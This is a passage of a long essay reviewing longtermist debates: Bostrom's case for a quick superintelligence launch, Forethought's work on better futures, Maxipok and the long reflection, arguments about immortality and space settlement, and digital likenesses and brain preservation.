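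Another reader tested the 97% result by comparing two deals. In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second deal monstrous, yet the first is worse for anyone who cares about the future, since it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that he had meant the model to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, although his paper does list the figure under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk". He also suggested that killing people at random may be worse than letting a dangerous technology develop, and that the second deal produces a far more unequal result.

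Haggstrom suspects that such replies let Bostrom encourage haste and then say that he was only exploring one moral view. The paper does state that its analysis supports no particular policy, and Bostrom told his critics that he regards the person-affecting view as only part of a more complicated ethics. But a slogan about moving swiftly is likely to reach more people than these qualifications.

Some readers thought the model was too optimistic even about people now alive. A small group might control the superintelligence and keep the treatments for themselves, or hold everyone else in permanent servitude. The general formula cannot represent permanent servitude, because it requires life after a successful launch to have a positive value. If a miserable life of 1,400 years is as bad as a happy one is good, each percentage point of probability of servitude cancels the benefit of a percentage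 point of probability of success.

### Other ways to keep people alive

The case for launching soon assumes that people who die before the launch are lost for good. Several readers objected that brain preservation might save them. One noted that the same argument supports cryonics equally well if the chance of an AI catastrophe is replaced with the chance that cryonics fails, and that cryonics puts nobody else at risk. Another thought it absurd to launch immediately at a 50% risk if a later superintelligence could probably recover people from their preserved brains.

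Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would justify a later launch. He saw a decent chance that current methods already preserve enough for revival, but noted that hardly anyone uses them and that few people want to wake up cut off from the society they knew. By an estimate from his basic model, if everyone who died were preserved and a later superintelligence could revive half of them, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year would rise from eight months to about seven years.

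Better medicine could also leave people now alive with much less to lose by waiting, without anyone having to die first. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for AI to become safe, because most people could expect to live that long. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the pace of safety research in detail. Bostrom replied only that progress had been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

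## The case for keeping the future open

A civilisation could survive the arrival of superintelligence, cure ageing and settle other galaxies, and still achieve only a small part of what was possible. MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, think this is likely. They want people to put off irreversible decisions until it is clearer what is worth doing.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, compares preventing existential catastrophe with improving the futures in which humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century, and a surviving civilisation would on average achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Removing all the risk would raise it to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%. The second gain is 36 times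 the first. These figures are close to MacAskill's own views, but they leave out how hard each improvement would be. He considers this the strongest objection to his case and claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

### How one mistake could remove most of the value

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a future that most people would gladly accept. A hundred billion people live happily and can do almost anything they like as long as it harms nobody. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this common-sense utopia and list errors that could spoil it without troubling the people in it.

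The citizens of a future society might own digital minds as property, and these minds could far outnumber them. They might fill the world with blissful beings who know nothing and have no friends, or they might pursue friendship and knowledge when only pleasure matters. If the total view is right, even a population of a hundred billion could be a mistake because it is too small. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view, though they don't say which answers are correct. They also point out that past societies often saw nothing wrong with slavery or the subjection of women.

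One such error could remove most of a future's value if that value is found by multiplying together its scores on the things that matter. Suppose there are five of these, each scored between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.9 on all five has a value of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If its score for the treatment of digital minds drops to 0.1, its value falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 0.066. This is a loss of 89%, even though the average score falls by only 18%.

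MacAskill and Moorhouse also draw the five scores at random. The average future is then worth about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034. The best 0.1% of futures reach 0.48, and fewer than 2% are worth even half that.

This model treats the scores as independent, which probably makes good futures look too rare. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds may also think carefully about population. If a single quality like this determined all five scores, the average future would be worth about 0.17, and about 13% of futures would be worth at least half as much as the best. Multiplying the scores is also an assumption. It suits some cases, such as a person who has everything except freedom from chronic pain, but someone could reasonably hold that happy, free lives keep most of their worth in a world without much variety.

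### Demanding and easygoing views

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure a future's value by comparing it with a gamble. A future is worth less than half as much as the best feasible one if a coin toss between the best one and extinction would be better than having that future for certain. Most people would surely choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over the coin toss, so on most people's view, a very good future is fairly easy to reach.

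The total view is far more demanding. On this view, a perfect society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve less than a billionth of the possible value. Even a civilisation that used every reachable galaxy would fall well short of that value unless it put nearly all its resources to almost the best use.

Someone might avoid this result by capping how much good a civilisation can add. Suppose the cap is 100 and common-sense utopia around one star is worth 50. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars could then get close to 100. But if the same scale applies separately to bad things, one star system's worth of misery takes away 50, so misusing one part in 10²² of the resources would halve the value. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the cap avoids this problem. But then, if a million galaxies of misery exactly balanced the happiness elsewhere, adding one small utopia would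 turn a worthless universe into a great one.

Forethought concludes that easygoing views are probably wrong. Its argument supports a weaker conclusion, because every available view has strange implications, including the one on which a coin toss that could end in extinction is better than common-sense utopia. Describing a future as worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible one can also mislead. As one participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out, such a future need not be barren, and might be today's world without its harm and pain.

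### Whether reflection or trade would correct the mistakes

Very few of the possible arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for flight. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether future people would aim for the best outcomes in the same way.

People today agree about the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Two people who walk in different directions from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. People who want the most pleasure and people who want to satisfy as many desires as possible both favour curing diseases now, but advanced technology could similarly divide them, because they would design very different minds.

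AI advisers might settle disputes about facts and expose bad reasoning. They would help less with people who don't want to change their aims, since such people may choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians usually do. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that people ignore them or avoid learning them. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to come to agree. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would have to pick the same experiences from an enormous range to want the same future.

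Great wealth might make people more generous once they have everything they want for themselves. So far there is little sign of this. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish wants, such as a longer life or more copies of oneself, may also have no limit.

Forethought is more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia and a small minority holds the total view. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. This might work even if very few people cared about the best outcome, provided they had something to offer.

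Trade helps much less when two groups each want all the matter in reach for different purposes. It also creates a risk of extortion, since someone indifferent to animals could threaten to torture them to get resources from people who care. And if a few people held all the power, there might be nobody to bargain for the best moral views. MacAskill once thought a surviving civilisation would achieve less than 1% of the possible value on average. In light of these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%, which is a personal judgement and not the output of a model.

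### The dispute over Maxipok

Bostrom's Maxipok rule is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this rule is sound only if futures are either nearly worthless or nearly the best, and nothing anyone does can produce a future in between. They call this assumption Dichotomy.

They give an example in which terrorists with advanced biological weapons pose a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, but following Maxipok would still mean choosing the government because it removes the extinction risk.

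Bostrom has suggested that any good enough civilisation would drift towards the best path. MacAskill and Assadi answer that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care. A cap on value could also make most futures in which humanity survives look nearly equal, but MacAskill and Assadi doubt that badness has a cap. If it has none, even a small chance of vast suffering could make human survival bad in expectation.

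Dichotomy might also hold if the best use of resources were thousands of times better than any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about that, but they think the future could fall in between even if it is true. If several groups divided the stars and only one, with a tenth of the resources, used its share in the best way, the future would achieve about a tenth of its potential.

Readers of their summary on the Effective Altruism Forum made some good replies. One said that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so a single counterexample doesn't refute it. The same reader suspected that most kinds of lock-in that lead away from the best outcomes would lose over 90% of the value, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. Another thought that if a vast number of groups divided up space, their differences would average out, and survival until then would again matter most.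 A third noted that the United States, China and Russia could more easily agree not to end the world than on which values to make permanent.

MacAskill and Assadi show that Maxipok can give bad advice, but not how often it does. They want people to work on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, whether or not it affects the risk of catastrophe.

### The long reflection and viatopia

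Ord and MacAskill have proposed a long reflection, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes MacAskill imagining perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years before setting out for the stars. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson quotes proposals that range from centuries to millions of years. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of 10,000 years would use only 0.001% of that time.

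MacAskill now prefers the broader idea of viatopia, of which the long reflection is one possible version. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a halfway state from which society is on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill compares aiming for viatopia to lost hikers climbing to higher ground to see more.

He contrasts this with designing an ideal society, since past utopias now look dreadful, and with fixing urgent problems one at a time. He thinks fixing problems one at a time gives people no way to decide whether to speed up AI for cures or slow it down for safety. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. Almost everyone could support these aims, but they conflict in practice, and the idea of viatopia doesn't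 yet settle how much risk to accept for faster cures either.

### Practical proposals

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new laws and institutions explicitly temporary, so that they lapse after, say, 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States. MacAskill thinks the same approach would suit decisions about the rights of AI systems and the use of space, where nobody yet knows enough to choose well.

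His other proposals include:

- delaying space settlement, perhaps with limits that apply only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's;
- slowing the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, for instance by keeping people involved in decisions or limiting how many chips and power stations countries build each year;
- making coups harder, by buying military AI from several suppliers and building systems that refuse to help anyone seize power;
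- giving AI advisers good characters, so that they question a leader's narrow aims instead of merely serving them.

MacAskill warns that many of these ideas may be misguided or even harmful. Some also conflict with each other. A country far ahead in AI could slow down without falling behind, but its lead would make it easier for a few people to take control of everything.

### The cost of waiting and the need for an enforcer

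Stocker objects that about 500 generations would have to make sacrifices for distant descendants. If medicine had to wait as well, everyone in those generations would die of causes that a faster civilisation might have cured. People might accept the wait if they lived long enough to see it end, but longer lives are among the changes that they are supposed to consider during the reflection before adopting.

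Defenders can reply that most progress could continue. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion of Hanson's post, one participant imagines pausing the most powerful AI for some decades while people still end poverty and treat major diseases. Computers might also shorten the debate. Stocker cites an estimate that all human thought so far amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, which a planet-sized computer of the kind Bostrom assumed could perform in a millionth of a second. But he adds that people would have to make many of the dangerous choices before they could build such a machine.

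A pause could also make people worse at thinking. According to *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, war and commerce punish groups that misunderstand the world, and without growth people would fight over fixed resources with moral propaganda. The essay recommends reflecting while the economy grows and settlers spread through space. Its case for growth is persuasive, though the long reflection may not have to stop growth. Its case for settlement is much weaker because settlement would be very hard to undo.

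Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. Hanson argues that many small choices add up, within decades, to changes that nobody could practically reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require a world government much more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People would get used to a static world, and if ending the pause needed broad agreement, a small group could keep it going forever. Even a 1% chance of this would mean an expected loss of 10 million years from a billion-year future, a thousand times the 10,000-year delay.

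One participant replied that the reflection could allow changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only those that could never be reversed. Hanson's supporters can fairly answer that these changes differ mostly in how hard they are to reverse. Temporary commitments are a better reply. If the pause lapsed unless a large majority renewed it, a small group could end it but could not prolong it. Someone could still break the rules early to claim the best territory. MacAskill hopes that rival governments would hold back because each could watch the other and respond, but this is more plausible for power stations than for secret software.

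### If reflection never converges

Stocker doubts that the debate would ever reach an answer. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that real values can conflict. Athens gave its citizens broad political participation and Sparta gave them discipline, and no society could fully have both. More time and intelligence would not remove such a conflict.

Forethought agrees that full convergence is unlikely, so it puts more hope in trade. Athenians and Spartans could live around different stars, as long as neither wanted everything. Reflection could still help people see which of their disagreements rest on mistakes and what they would accept in exchange for compromising on the others.

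MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people should act mainly as if broad convergence were possible, because they can achieve more if it is. Suppose views never converge and someone has a billionth of the world's power. Even if they became a hundred times as powerful, the future would gain less than a millionth of the value it would have if they controlled everything. If many people would converge, a career spent reducing catastrophic risk or improving institutions could plausibly do more good than that increase in power. This is a reason to try reflection, but not to commit 10,000 years to it on the assumption that it will succeed.

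## The case against endless life and expansion into space

Bostrom and MacAskill disagree about how fast to move, but both think very long lives and a very large civilisation could be wonderful if people managed them well. Some philosophers think an endless life would go wrong however well people managed it. Other critics do not object to long life but fear that settlers would carry suffering and war into space, on a scale impossible on Earth.

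### Elina Makropulos

The best-known argument against living for ever comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams, in his essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973). The essay takes its heroine, Elina Makropulos, from a play by Karel Čapek. She has drunk an elixir that her father, a court physician, made for a sixteenth-century emperor, and she has been 42 for 300 years. Nothing matters to her any more, so she refuses another dose and dies.

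Williams thought death is bad for people who still have what he called categorical desires, because it frustrates those desires. Categorical desires give a person a reason to stay alive. A parent may want to see a child grow up, for example, or a writer may want to finish a book. Other desires, such as the desire for food, matter only if the person is going to be alive anyway.

Such desires might not last for ever. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could happen to a woman of that character and mean something to her will eventually have happened, and she will be bored. If her character keeps changing so that she always finds something new to care about, her distant successor will pursue aims that mean nothing to her now, and she has little reason to want that future for herself. Whether the successor would be the same person is a further question. A drug against boredom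 would not help. Williams saw boredom as close to a perception of how little one's surroundings still offer, so the drug would only stop Elina noticing this.

### Pleasures that come back

In "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994), the American philosopher John Martin Fischer replies that Williams overlooked a class of pleasures. Some pleasures do exhaust themselves, as when a woman climbs a mountain to prove that she can and has no need to climb it again. But the appetite for good food, music or sex returns after a while, and Fischer sees no reason why it should stop returning if people space these pleasures out. In "Immortality and Boredom" (2014), Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also distinguish desires for one's own experiences from desires about other people. Wanting one's children to be happy doesn't depend on a supply of experiences that could run out.

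A defender of Williams can answer that a good dinner makes life pleasant without giving anyone a reason to live another thousand years. Curiosity is a better candidate for such a reason. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to know how the universe works and may never finish finding out. It also mentions the suggestion that people could forget having satisfied a desire and enjoy satisfying it again. Forgetting is less promising because someone who forgets enough to find everything fresh may have lost much of the character that was supposed to last.

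The other half of the dilemma looks weaker. Few of the aims a person has at ten last until sixty, yet hardly anyone regards growing up as a misfortune. People can reasonably want a future in which they care about different things, provided each change makes sense to them at the time.

Gorman defends a more modest version of Williams's conclusion, in which a few people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living for ever but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. How much this matters depends on whether the person could later choose to die. Someone who could not die would be taking a terrible risk, but someone who had only stopped ageing could choose to die, as Elina did, and would have lost nothing by trying. An emulation might not have that choice if its owner could restart it.

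Elina was only 342, far short of the life expectancy of about 1,400 years that Bostrom's case for superintelligence assumed. Suppose everyone tired of life after another 300 years and chose to end it. Life expectancy after a successful launch would then be about 270 years, and the highest risk at which launching is better than never launching would fall from 97% to 85%. Boredom is therefore a much stronger objection to eternal life than to a few extra centuries, and on this timescale it barely affects the case for saving people now alive.

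Nobody has direct evidence about endless life, since the longest life on record lasted 122 years. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009), a review of the debate over Williams's essay, concludes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims. That seems right, and it favours letting people find out for themselves over deciding the matter in advance.

### Purpose when nothing needs doing

Even someone who never tires of music or physics might miss being useful. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world", in which technology has matured and machines do every practical task better than people. People would lose paid work, but the larger problem is that they would also have less reason to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into their heads. A parent might find that a robot was better at raising the child.

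Bostrom distinguishes boredom, a feeling that technology could abolish, from boringness, a lack of anything worth being interested in. Williams's objection to the drug therefore still needs an answer, and Bostrom gives several. A solved world could contain intense pleasure and experiences of great beauty. People could do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals, as players do in a game. Some purposes would also survive because of other people. If a friend wants a letter from you, for example, a machine cannot write it for you.

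The letter is the most convincing of these because it is worth writing without an invented obstacle. But writing it is a modest purpose compared with curing a disease, and people who want the world to need them would lose something that Bostrom has no replacement for. They would lose it even in a life of 80 years, so the worry about purpose is an objection to solving every problem rather than to living a long time.

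### Whether life needs an ending

Leon Kass, a physician who chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, thinks mortality is good for people. In "L'Chaim and Its Limits" (2001) he asks whether a professional tennis player would really enjoy playing 25% more games. He argues that knowing time is short makes people take life seriously, and that only someone who can die can show courage by risking death for others. In his view, Homer's immortal gods have nothing at stake and are frivolous. Kass also thinks people who crave more life for themselves turn away from the children who ought to succeed them.

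Much of life's seriousness would survive without ageing. A daughter would still be six only once, however long her father lived. At a death rate of 0.07% a year, a 500-year-old could still die tomorrow and would have more to lose than anyone today. Risking death would therefore take more courage, at least for people without backup copies.

Kass's point about children is harder to answer. If 8 billion people had a life expectancy of 1,400 years and their number stayed constant, there would be fewer than 6 million births a year, compared with about 130 million now. Children under 18 would make up little more than 1% of the population. The old would also keep their property and positions for centuries, and rulers who never died would be worse still. A society could require people to give up jobs and offices without requiring them to die, but it could not also have many children unless it found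 more room, most obviously in space.

### How settlers could multiply suffering

Expanding into space could create more miserable people as well as more happy ones. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, gives a probability of about 70% that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented. He suggests that settlers might spread wildlife to other planets, where most animals would die painful deaths soon after birth, as they do on Earth. Scientists might also simulate evolution in enough detail for the simulated animals to feel pain. And a civilisation might run vast numbers of simple learning programs, some of which suffered, because the programs were useful and nobody with power cared about their suffering.

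In *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), Tobias Baumann, who researches how to prevent future suffering, classifies the risks of such suffering by cause. Suffering can be a by-product of something people want, as in factory farming. It can be deliberate, when someone acts from cruelty or carries out a threat. It can also happen naturally, as among wild animals. Only the deliberate kind requires malice, so a civilisation of fairly decent people could still produce an enormous amount of suffering.

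Humane settlers might relieve suffering too, and some people hope for missions to rescue animals on other worlds. Tomasik doubts that this would outweigh the suffering that settlement would cause. Nobody has found any animals on other worlds, and environmentalists might insist on leaving them alone. More importantly, life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. A civilisation that captured the rest could run so many minds that it would add to total suffering unless hardly any of them suffered.

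The 70% covers only suffering, not happiness. By that measure, almost any population growth makes things worse, because more people means more total suffering. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković similarly criticizes the philosopher Torres for warning in 2018 of simulated beings in agony without mentioning happy ones. Whether expansion would be good on balance depends on how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering.

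Suppose all lives are either good or miserable, and expansion has a 90% chance of going well, with one life in 1,000 miserable, and a 10% chance of going badly, with half of all lives miserable. The expected share of miserable lives is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5.1%. If the settlers filled the Virgo Supercluster with 10³⁸ emulated people, as Bostrom imagined, the expected number of miserable people would be about 5 × 10³⁶. The table shows what 100 lives in such a future would be worth on average.

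| Good lives needed to make up for one miserable life | Net value of 100 lives, in good lives |
|---|---|
| 1 | +90 |
| 10 | +44 |
| 19 | about 0 |
| 100 | −414 |

Two people could agree on every fact about this future and still disagree about whether it should exist. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would reject it, and would reject even a future with 10³⁵ happy people and a single victim. On the usual version of the total view, a miserable life can count for more than one good life, because agony may be more intense than ordinary contentment. For one miserable life to count for as much as 19 good ones, though, the agony would have to be far more intense, or suffering would have to matter more than equally intense happiness.

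About 98% of the expected suffering comes from the one chance in ten that expansion goes badly. Halving that chance would raise the break-even point from 19 good lives to about 38. This fits the advice in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, which compares preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures. Preventing extinction makes it more likely that there will be a future, but often does little to improve it.

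Torres would instead choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. According to Danaher's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres concludes that every second of delay in settling space is immensely desirable. But a civilisation that stayed on Earth could also end in extinction or endless tyranny, so the rule doesn't clearly favour staying. The rule also ignores how likely the worst outcome is, which makes it a poor way to choose when every option has some small chance of a terrible outcome.

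Whether expansion from Earth would increase suffering depends partly on whether aliens would otherwise settle the same region. Tomasik supposes that humane settlers from Earth would cause half as much suffering as alien ones. But he also supposes an even chance that people with humane values would lose control of the expansion, in which case it would cause as much suffering as an alien one. On average, Earth's expansion would then cause 75% as much suffering as an alien one, so it would reduce suffering only if the probability that aliens would otherwise settle the region is above 75%. MacAskill puts that probability at roughly 50%, so on these assumptions humanity would do less harm by not expanding. Tomasik's estimate that humane settlers would cause half as much suffering is a guess, and a more humane civilisation would change the answer.

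Tomasik nevertheless advises people who share his fears not to fight expansion. They would probably lose, because those who keep developing the technology will end up with most of the power. He would rather offer a bargain in which supporters of expansion can settle other galaxies if they agree not to spread wildlife or run simulations that suffer. Forethought hopes for the same kind of trade between rival moral views. People who want happy descendants would give up very little by accepting Tomasik's bargain.

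### Deudney's divided worlds

*Dark Skies* (2020), by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, argues against space settlement on grounds that don't depend on how anyone weighs suffering. Crawford (2022) explains in a review of the book that Deudney wants more space science, more satellites to monitor arms treaties and the environment, and a defence against asteroids. But he wants humanity to give up colonies and large construction projects in space for at least several centuries.

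Deudney expects settlers on different worlds to eventually become separate species with little sympathy for one another. Their bodies would adapt to different conditions through natural selection and, much faster, through technology, and their customs and beliefs would also diverge. The settlers on each world would arm themselves because they could not be sure what the others intended, and their neighbours would see those weapons as a threat.

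The weapons could be terrible because equipment that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. The Earth would be at a disadvantage in such a war. Boston Review's *Dark Skies*, a sympathetic account of the book, points out that a rocket must reach about 25,000 miles an hour to escape the Earth's gravity, while an attacker on the Moon or Mars could launch much more easily. Deudney thinks the permanent danger would also destroy freedom. A world government with no rivals would have no outside enemy to arm against, but once there were colonies, it would be one armed power among several, with an excuse to control its citizens closely.

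The usual case for settlement is that a species on several planets is harder to wipe out. Crawford, who supports settlement, concedes that asteroids weaken part of this case. Without some interplanetary government, he thinks a large asteroid is almost certainly more likely to be aimed at the Earth in the next few centuries than to hit it naturally. Ćirković cites a traditional estimate of one in 100 million a year, or one in a million per century, for an impact that causes human extinction. Technology that removed this risk would do more harm than good if it brought a two-in-a-million chance per century of an equally deadly deliberate strike.

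Al Globus, a prominent advocate of space settlement, answers in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* that asteroids make poor weapons. Engineers can make an asteroid miss the Earth by speeding it up or delaying it by just a few minutes, but to make one hit, they must predict its path precisely, often years or decades ahead. Defenders would have the same years to notice it and push it back. An attacker with nuclear warheads could strike sooner and hide the preparations. Globus also complains that Deudney gives no numbers, which is fair, although Globus's own list of threats has no probabilities either.

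Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, suggests that the danger might be temporary. It would be greatest when a few states could move asteroids and nobody could reliably stop them, and would then fall as defences improved. This is plausible for asteroids, but people alive during the most dangerous period would still be at risk. Deudney's proposal that no single government or company should control the technology would help during that period.

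### Government across the planets and the stars

Crawford's larger reply is that Deudney blames space for a political problem. Countries on Earth already lack a common government, and Crawford argues that they will have to solve this to survive, whether or not anyone settles Mars. In *Brightening the Skies* (2022), a chapter written in answer to Deudney, he proposes a federal world government with limited powers, which colonies could join from the start. Distance need not prevent this, since a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, whereas news took days or weeks to cross the United States in 1787.

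Deudney replies that if people cannot build such institutions on Earth, where conditions are most favourable, they are even less likely to build them between hostile planets. This argument is strong, but it supports settling space after there is a working world government, while Crawford wants the two to develop together. They differ mainly over whether settlers would wait.

Crawford's comparison fails between stars, because help would take too long to arrive for a police force to work. In Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), Torres points out that a call for help from a planet 20 light years away would take 20 years to arrive, and that a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 80 to get there. Torres also doubts that threats of retaliation would keep the peace, because with billions of inhabited worlds a victim might not know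 who had attacked.

The same distances make attack unattractive. Danaher asks why anyone would care what neighbours 200 light years away were doing. Ćirković argues that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in supplies and information, and could destroy anything worth stealing before the invaders reached it. Raiders who wanted resources would do better going to one of the billions of undefended stars. A weapon able to scatter a galaxy's stars would need the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns, and Ćirković knows of no process that could supply it.

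These replies deal well with wars of plunder, but less well with a world that might strike first because it expected its neighbour to become dangerous, or with fanatics who wanted to destroy everyone. They also don't cover disasters such as vacuum decay, which would not require an invasion, although one reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objected that most such disasters either allow a defence or depend on doubtful physics.

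Ćirković also objects that if different kinds of people cannot live together, as Torres argues, then genetic engineering and digital minds are dangerous on Earth too, where enemies are far easier to reach. Preventing diversity on Earth would take a repressive government, and he points out that many of history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity.

### Insurance and the price of waiting

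Globus's best argument for settlement is insurance. If independent settlements existed elsewhere, a nuclear war that killed everyone on Earth would not end humanity, and the survivors could one day repopulate the planet. However, a settlement provides this insurance only once it can survive without supplies from Earth, and Globus himself thinks even the first settlement is many decades away. Until settlements are self-sufficient, settlers would share most of Earth's dangers, and the machinery for moving asteroids might already exist.

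Under Bostrom's trade-off between delay and existential risk, a 500-year ban on space settlement would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than one in two million. It would be a mistake if it raised the risk by that much, for instance by leaving humanity on one planet when a disaster struck. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either effect.

Crawford worries that a civilisation that waits several centuries might miss its only chance to leave. Milligan doubts that it could wait at all. He thinks the case for stopping would fail even if the danger were ten times greater, because there is no realistic way to stop. Countries and companies already want to go, and someone would have to hold all of them back for centuries. Hanson raised the same problem about the long reflection, but a ban on settlement would be easier to enforce than a ban on every irreversible change, because a rocket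 large enough to carry a colony is very hard to hide.

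## Can a mind be stored after death?

The case for building superintelligence soon would be weaker if people who died in the meantime could be stored and brought back later. "Digital immortality" can mean either making a program that imitates a person by drawing on their records or preserving the brain itself. Anyone can make such a program today, but it holds only what the person happened to express. A brain holds far more, though nobody knows how to extract that information.

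### Likenesses made from records

A language model learns to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text, so it starts out writing like people in general. The simplest way to make it write like one person is to put that person's messages or interviews into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, with an instruction to imitate that person. If this material is too long for the prompt, a search program can pick out the passages relevant to each question.

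Developers can also fine-tune the model on a person's old conversations. They split the conversations into examples, each pairing some messages with the reply the person sent, and adjust the model's internal numbers to make those replies more probable. The model can then reproduce the person's jokes and turns of phrase, but not memories missing from the records.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely a likeness can match a living person. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, and played games for real money. The researchers used a language model to predict each person's answers. Two weeks later the participants answered again,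 which showed how consistent their own answers were.

The last column of the table treats guessing the commonest answer as 0% and a person's own consistency as 100%.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Position between guessing and consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
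| The same, with a model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

An earlier version of the study reported that likenesses based on interviews were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates public opinion on Canadian AI policy, still quotes that figure. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who knew nothing about a participant and always guessed the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale.

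The interviews contained answers to about 10% of the survey questions and clues to about 40%. For the rest, the model presumably relied on what similar people tend to say. Even so, the fullest simulations were more than stereotypes. They agreed with the person they imitated 73% of the time, and with a simulation given no information about that person 64% of the time. They were worse at predicting behavior. In the games, they were no more accurate than assuming that everyone made the average choice.

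None of these tests required a private memory. The futurist Martine Rothblatt hopes for conscious "mindclones", but ChinaTechNews' *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) lists them as available only "in unconscious formats".

A likeness may still comfort a grieving family, who could hear familiar stories again. But a program that gets more than a quarter of survey answers wrong will probably also invent opinions on matters the family cares about much more. A son who asks whether his father forgave him will get a fluent answer that nobody can check. People who make a likeness of themselves while alive can at least correct it, or decide they don't want one.

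### Fixing a brain before cooling it

Cold stops a brain from decaying, but freezing forms ice crystals that tear the tissue. Cryonics companies therefore pump in cryoprotectants, chemicals that work like antifreeze, so that the brain vitrifies, or turns into a kind of glass, instead of freezing.

In 2015 Aurelia Song and Greg Fahy, at the Californian research company 21st Century Medicine, published a method that adds a step from ordinary neuroscience. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation works as follows:

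1. A pump washes the blood out through the arteries.
2. The pump then delivers an aldehyde, a chemical such as formaldehyde that ties proteins together and holds the tissue in place.
3. Cryoprotectant follows slowly, after another chemical has loosened the barrier between the blood vessels and the brain.
4. The brain cools to about −135°C and becomes a glass.

Fixing the tissue delays decay, which leaves more time for the third step. However, no current technology can undo the chemical bonds that fixing creates, so warming a fixed brain would not revive its owner. Revival would require either an emulation or machines able to repair the brain molecule by molecule.

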